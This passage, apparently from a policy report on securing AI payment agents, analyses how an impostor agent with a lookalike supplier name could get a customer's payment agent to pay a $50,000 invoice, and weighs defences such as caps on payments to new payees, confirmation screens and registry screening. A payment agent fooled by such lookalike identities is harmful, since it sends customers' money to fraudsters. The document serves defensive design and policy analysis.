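A procedure that covered lookalikes would still have to be fast. If an impostor sends 100 invoices evenly over a day and the authority removes it after four hours, about 83 of the invoices will fail. If the impostor sends all 100 in the first ten minutes and the customers' agents pay on receipt, removal after four hours stops none of the payments. A customer can make takedown more useful by holding the first payment to any new payee for a day, much as Android will make people wait before installing an unverified app.

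Removal also takes time to reach the payment agent. GLEIF estimates that software can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond with a stored copy of their status, but needs several seconds to fetch everything afresh. At 28 million purchases a day, GLEIF's figure for US rides, groceries and similar purchases, checking takes less than one server with stored copies and thousands if everything is fetched afresh. Most systems will therefore keep copies for a while, and a revoked agent will keep working until those copies expire.

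### Limits on the payment itself

Spending caps, a fresh confirmation from a person, receipts and a way to undo a payment can help when identity checks have failed. GLEIF argues that tight control over what agents do may make up for the lack of a universal way to identify them. Loosemore relies on limits whenever an agent arrives without evidence. Card networks have long used spending limits and reversals, and since 2025 they have adapted their systems for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses special tokens for agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user either confirms each purchase or signs rules in advance.

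A signed rule can still be ambiguous if it identifies the supplier only by name. If a user authorises "up to $60,000 to Marlow Pumps", a language model still has to decide whether the rule covers `marlowpumps-billing.example`. If the rule gives the supplier's real domain or LEI, the model doesn't have to interpret the name.

A cap on payments to new payees limits the loss but doesn't establish who the supplier is. Suppose again that 2% of first invoices come from impostors, and that the average first invoice is $50,000. Without a cap, the expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 per first invoice. If the payment agent can send a new payee only $500 until someone confirms the payee by another route, the expected loss falls to $10. An impostor could pose as 100 new suppliers and collect $50,000, so the customer also needs a cap on total payments to new payees. The main drawback is that the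 other 98% of new suppliers have to wait for most of their money.

Receipts help with investigation and recovery. Kotz summarises comments to the US government in which two industry coalitions call for durable logs so that organisations can reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility. A receipt would show that the agent paid `marlowpumps-billing.example`, which could help other customers recognise the same impostor.

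Whether a payment can be reversed depends on how it was made. A card issuer can often reverse a card payment. A bank can ask for a transfer to be returned, but by then the impostor may have emptied the account. Cryptocurrency payments are usually final. GLEIF cites press reports from June 2026 that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard are building a joint system for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. If agents start paying suppliers that way, the checks before payment will matter more.

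### Whether a confirmation screen brings the display name back

A person who has to approve a payment sees a few words on a screen. If those words come from the agent card, the screen might read "Pay $50,000 to Marlow Pumps Invoicing?" The impostor chose that name. The cryptographic checks all happen out of sight, and the decision again depends on a free-text label. The answer is therefore yes, unless the customer's software writes the screen from facts it already holds:

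| Screen built from the impostor's text | Screen built from the customer's records |
|---|---|
| Pay Marlow Pumps Invoicing $50,000? | Pay a NEW payee $50,000? |
| "Verified agent" badge | You have paid a similar name, `marlowpumps.example`, 14 times |
| Invoice 2291, overdue | The bank account is not the one you used before |

The second screen shows the customer the warning, which matters because people rarely notice when a familiar sign is missing. For a first payment, though, the customer has no record to compare it with, so the screen is most useful if it prompts them to call a number that didn't come from the invoice.

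People also stop reading screens that appear too often. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future* that agents that ask for permission too often train people to click "allow" without thinking. They compare this to attacks in which a thief sends login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. A company pays 1,000 invoices a month, 20 of them to new payees or new bank accounts, and one of those 20 is fraudulent. If the agent asks for approval of every invoice, one request in 1,000 should be refused. If it asks only about the 20, one in 20 should be refused, and staff have time to look into each. The company could approve routine payments in advance, as in the "flight plans" that NIST says AI companies are developing for agents' actions.

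Banks already run one check that doesn't rely on the invoice. Since 9 October 2025, EU law has required payment providers in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer approves a transfer, and to warn the customer if they don't match. A fraudster using an account in an unrelated name would trigger the warning, but one who registers a company called Marlow Pumps Billing and opens an account for it would get a close match at worst. Businesses may also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which is how many companies pay their suppliers.

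### The $50,000 invoice under each remedy

GLEIF's design for a supplier-payment pilot gives a realistic order of events. Adding the impostor's registration at the start, the steps are:

1. The impostor registers its domain and agent.
2. The agent sends the invoice.
3. The payment agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record.
4. The payment agent checks who sent the invoice.
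5. Separate software checks the payment against the customer's rules.
6. The bank or payment network moves the money.
7. The payment agent files a signed record.

The third step doesn't involve names, and it would stop a completely invented bill. To get past it, the impostor needs to know about a real order, perhaps from reading stolen email. The table shows what each remedy would achieve alone against an impostor that knows about such an order.

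| Remedy | Step at which it acts | Customer has paid Marlow Pumps before | First payment to Marlow Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified legal identity | Sender check | Stopped, if the real LEI is on file | Passes with its own company's LEI, unless the customer gets the right code elsewhere |
| Screening at registration | Registration | Stopped only if the registry checks for affixes | The same |
| Known contacts | Customer's rules | Stopped | Held until someone adds the payee; passes if that person trusts the contact details on the invoice |
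| Monitoring and takedown | Any time after registration | Passes if the payment comes before the removal | The same |
| Cap of $500 for new payees | Customer's rules | Gets $500; the rest waits for confirmation | The same |

A list enforced by ordinary code is enough by itself for existing suppliers. No remedy is complete for a new supplier, but a $500 cap combined with a phone call to an independently found number gives strong protection. An impostor would have to control that number to pass the check, and could get only $500 while waiting for the call.

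These results assume that the impostor uses a similar name. If thieves took over the real firm's domain and keys, its agent would pass the identity check, the screening and the known-contact list. Limits would help only if the thieves did something unusual, such as changing the bank account.

### Who should judge resemblance

Mohan argues that registries, which run domain endings, and registrars, which sell the names, can work together to flag lookalike registrations quickly. They do see a name before anyone else. But a registrar earns money from every sale, including sales to impostors and to firms that buy names to keep impostors away. It also can't see the display name someone later gives an agent. Mozilla put the duty on registries, which can at least apply one rule to every name under an ending, but the registry for .com has no control over the same name under .org.

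Operators of app stores and agent directories can see an entry's name, logo and how the software behaves, and can remove it within hours. They also make mistakes that are hard to challenge. Apple let fake Sparrow Wallet apps through and then flagged the real developer's account for termination. A company that runs a directory and sells its own agents also has a reason to favor them.

Courts and UDRP panels can hear both sides and protect a small firm that chose its name in good faith. But they are too slow to prevent payment of a fraudulent invoice, and a court's order may have little effect on a fraudster in another country.

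The customer's own software has the best evidence of whether this is the same party the customer dealt with before. Chrome uses this kind of evidence when it compares a site's domain name with the user's browsing history. The software can be strict because a wrong answer affects only one customer, who can overrule it. It has no such evidence when the customer deals with a party for the first time.

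The customer's software should check known parties, directories should screen what they show to people looking for a firm for the first time, and panels and courts should decide who may keep a disputed name. Directories are currently the weakest part of this arrangement because most of them accept nearly anyone.

### What official bodies are deciding

| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Visa and Mastercard | Had systems for agent payments in live use |
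| 8 January 2026 | NIST | Asked the public how to secure AI agents |
| 5 February 2026 | NIST | Proposed a project on agent identity, with comments until 2 April |
| 30 April to 12 August 2026 | ICANN | Scheduled window for new top-level domain applications |
| 27 August and 27 October 2026 | NIST | Published posts on identity practice and design principles for agents |

None of these steps sets a rule on when one agent's name is too close to another's. NIST's work began with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) then outlined the identity project. The project covers agents that organisations run and control on their own systems. Its first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the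 one that sent the $50,000 invoice.

The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), whose November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, covered a planned demonstration. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

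Consumer agents are further behind. NIST says that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is at an early stage with credentials that would tie an agent to its user. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US government agencies have no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

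Companies may want endings meant for agents in ICANN's new round. Its reviewers compare each proposed ending with existing and competing ones, so they could object to two that look alike. They don't review the names that people will later buy under an ending. Under the rules from the previous round, trademark owners get an early chance to register those names, and buyers get a warning if their name exactly matches a recorded trademark. The name `marlowpumps-billing` would not match, so the firm would have to find it and file a complaint.

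The payment networks decide which agents to approve, so they can refuse a misleading name, but their published designs deal mainly with whether an agent has permission to pay. Visa's directory could still become a strong check on lookalikes if Visa compared names when it approved each agent.

The EU has moved furthest on the identity of companies. GLEIF notes that the EU's revised identity rules recognise the LEI as an optional item in a company's digital identity data, and the European Commission proposed a digital wallet for businesses in November 2025. A customer's agent could one day ask a supplier's wallet for its LEI. Courtney and colleagues write that Article 50 of the AI Act points towards mandatory verifiable identity for agents, but this reads too much into the article. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and an impostor's agent could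 truthfully disclose that while using another firm's name.
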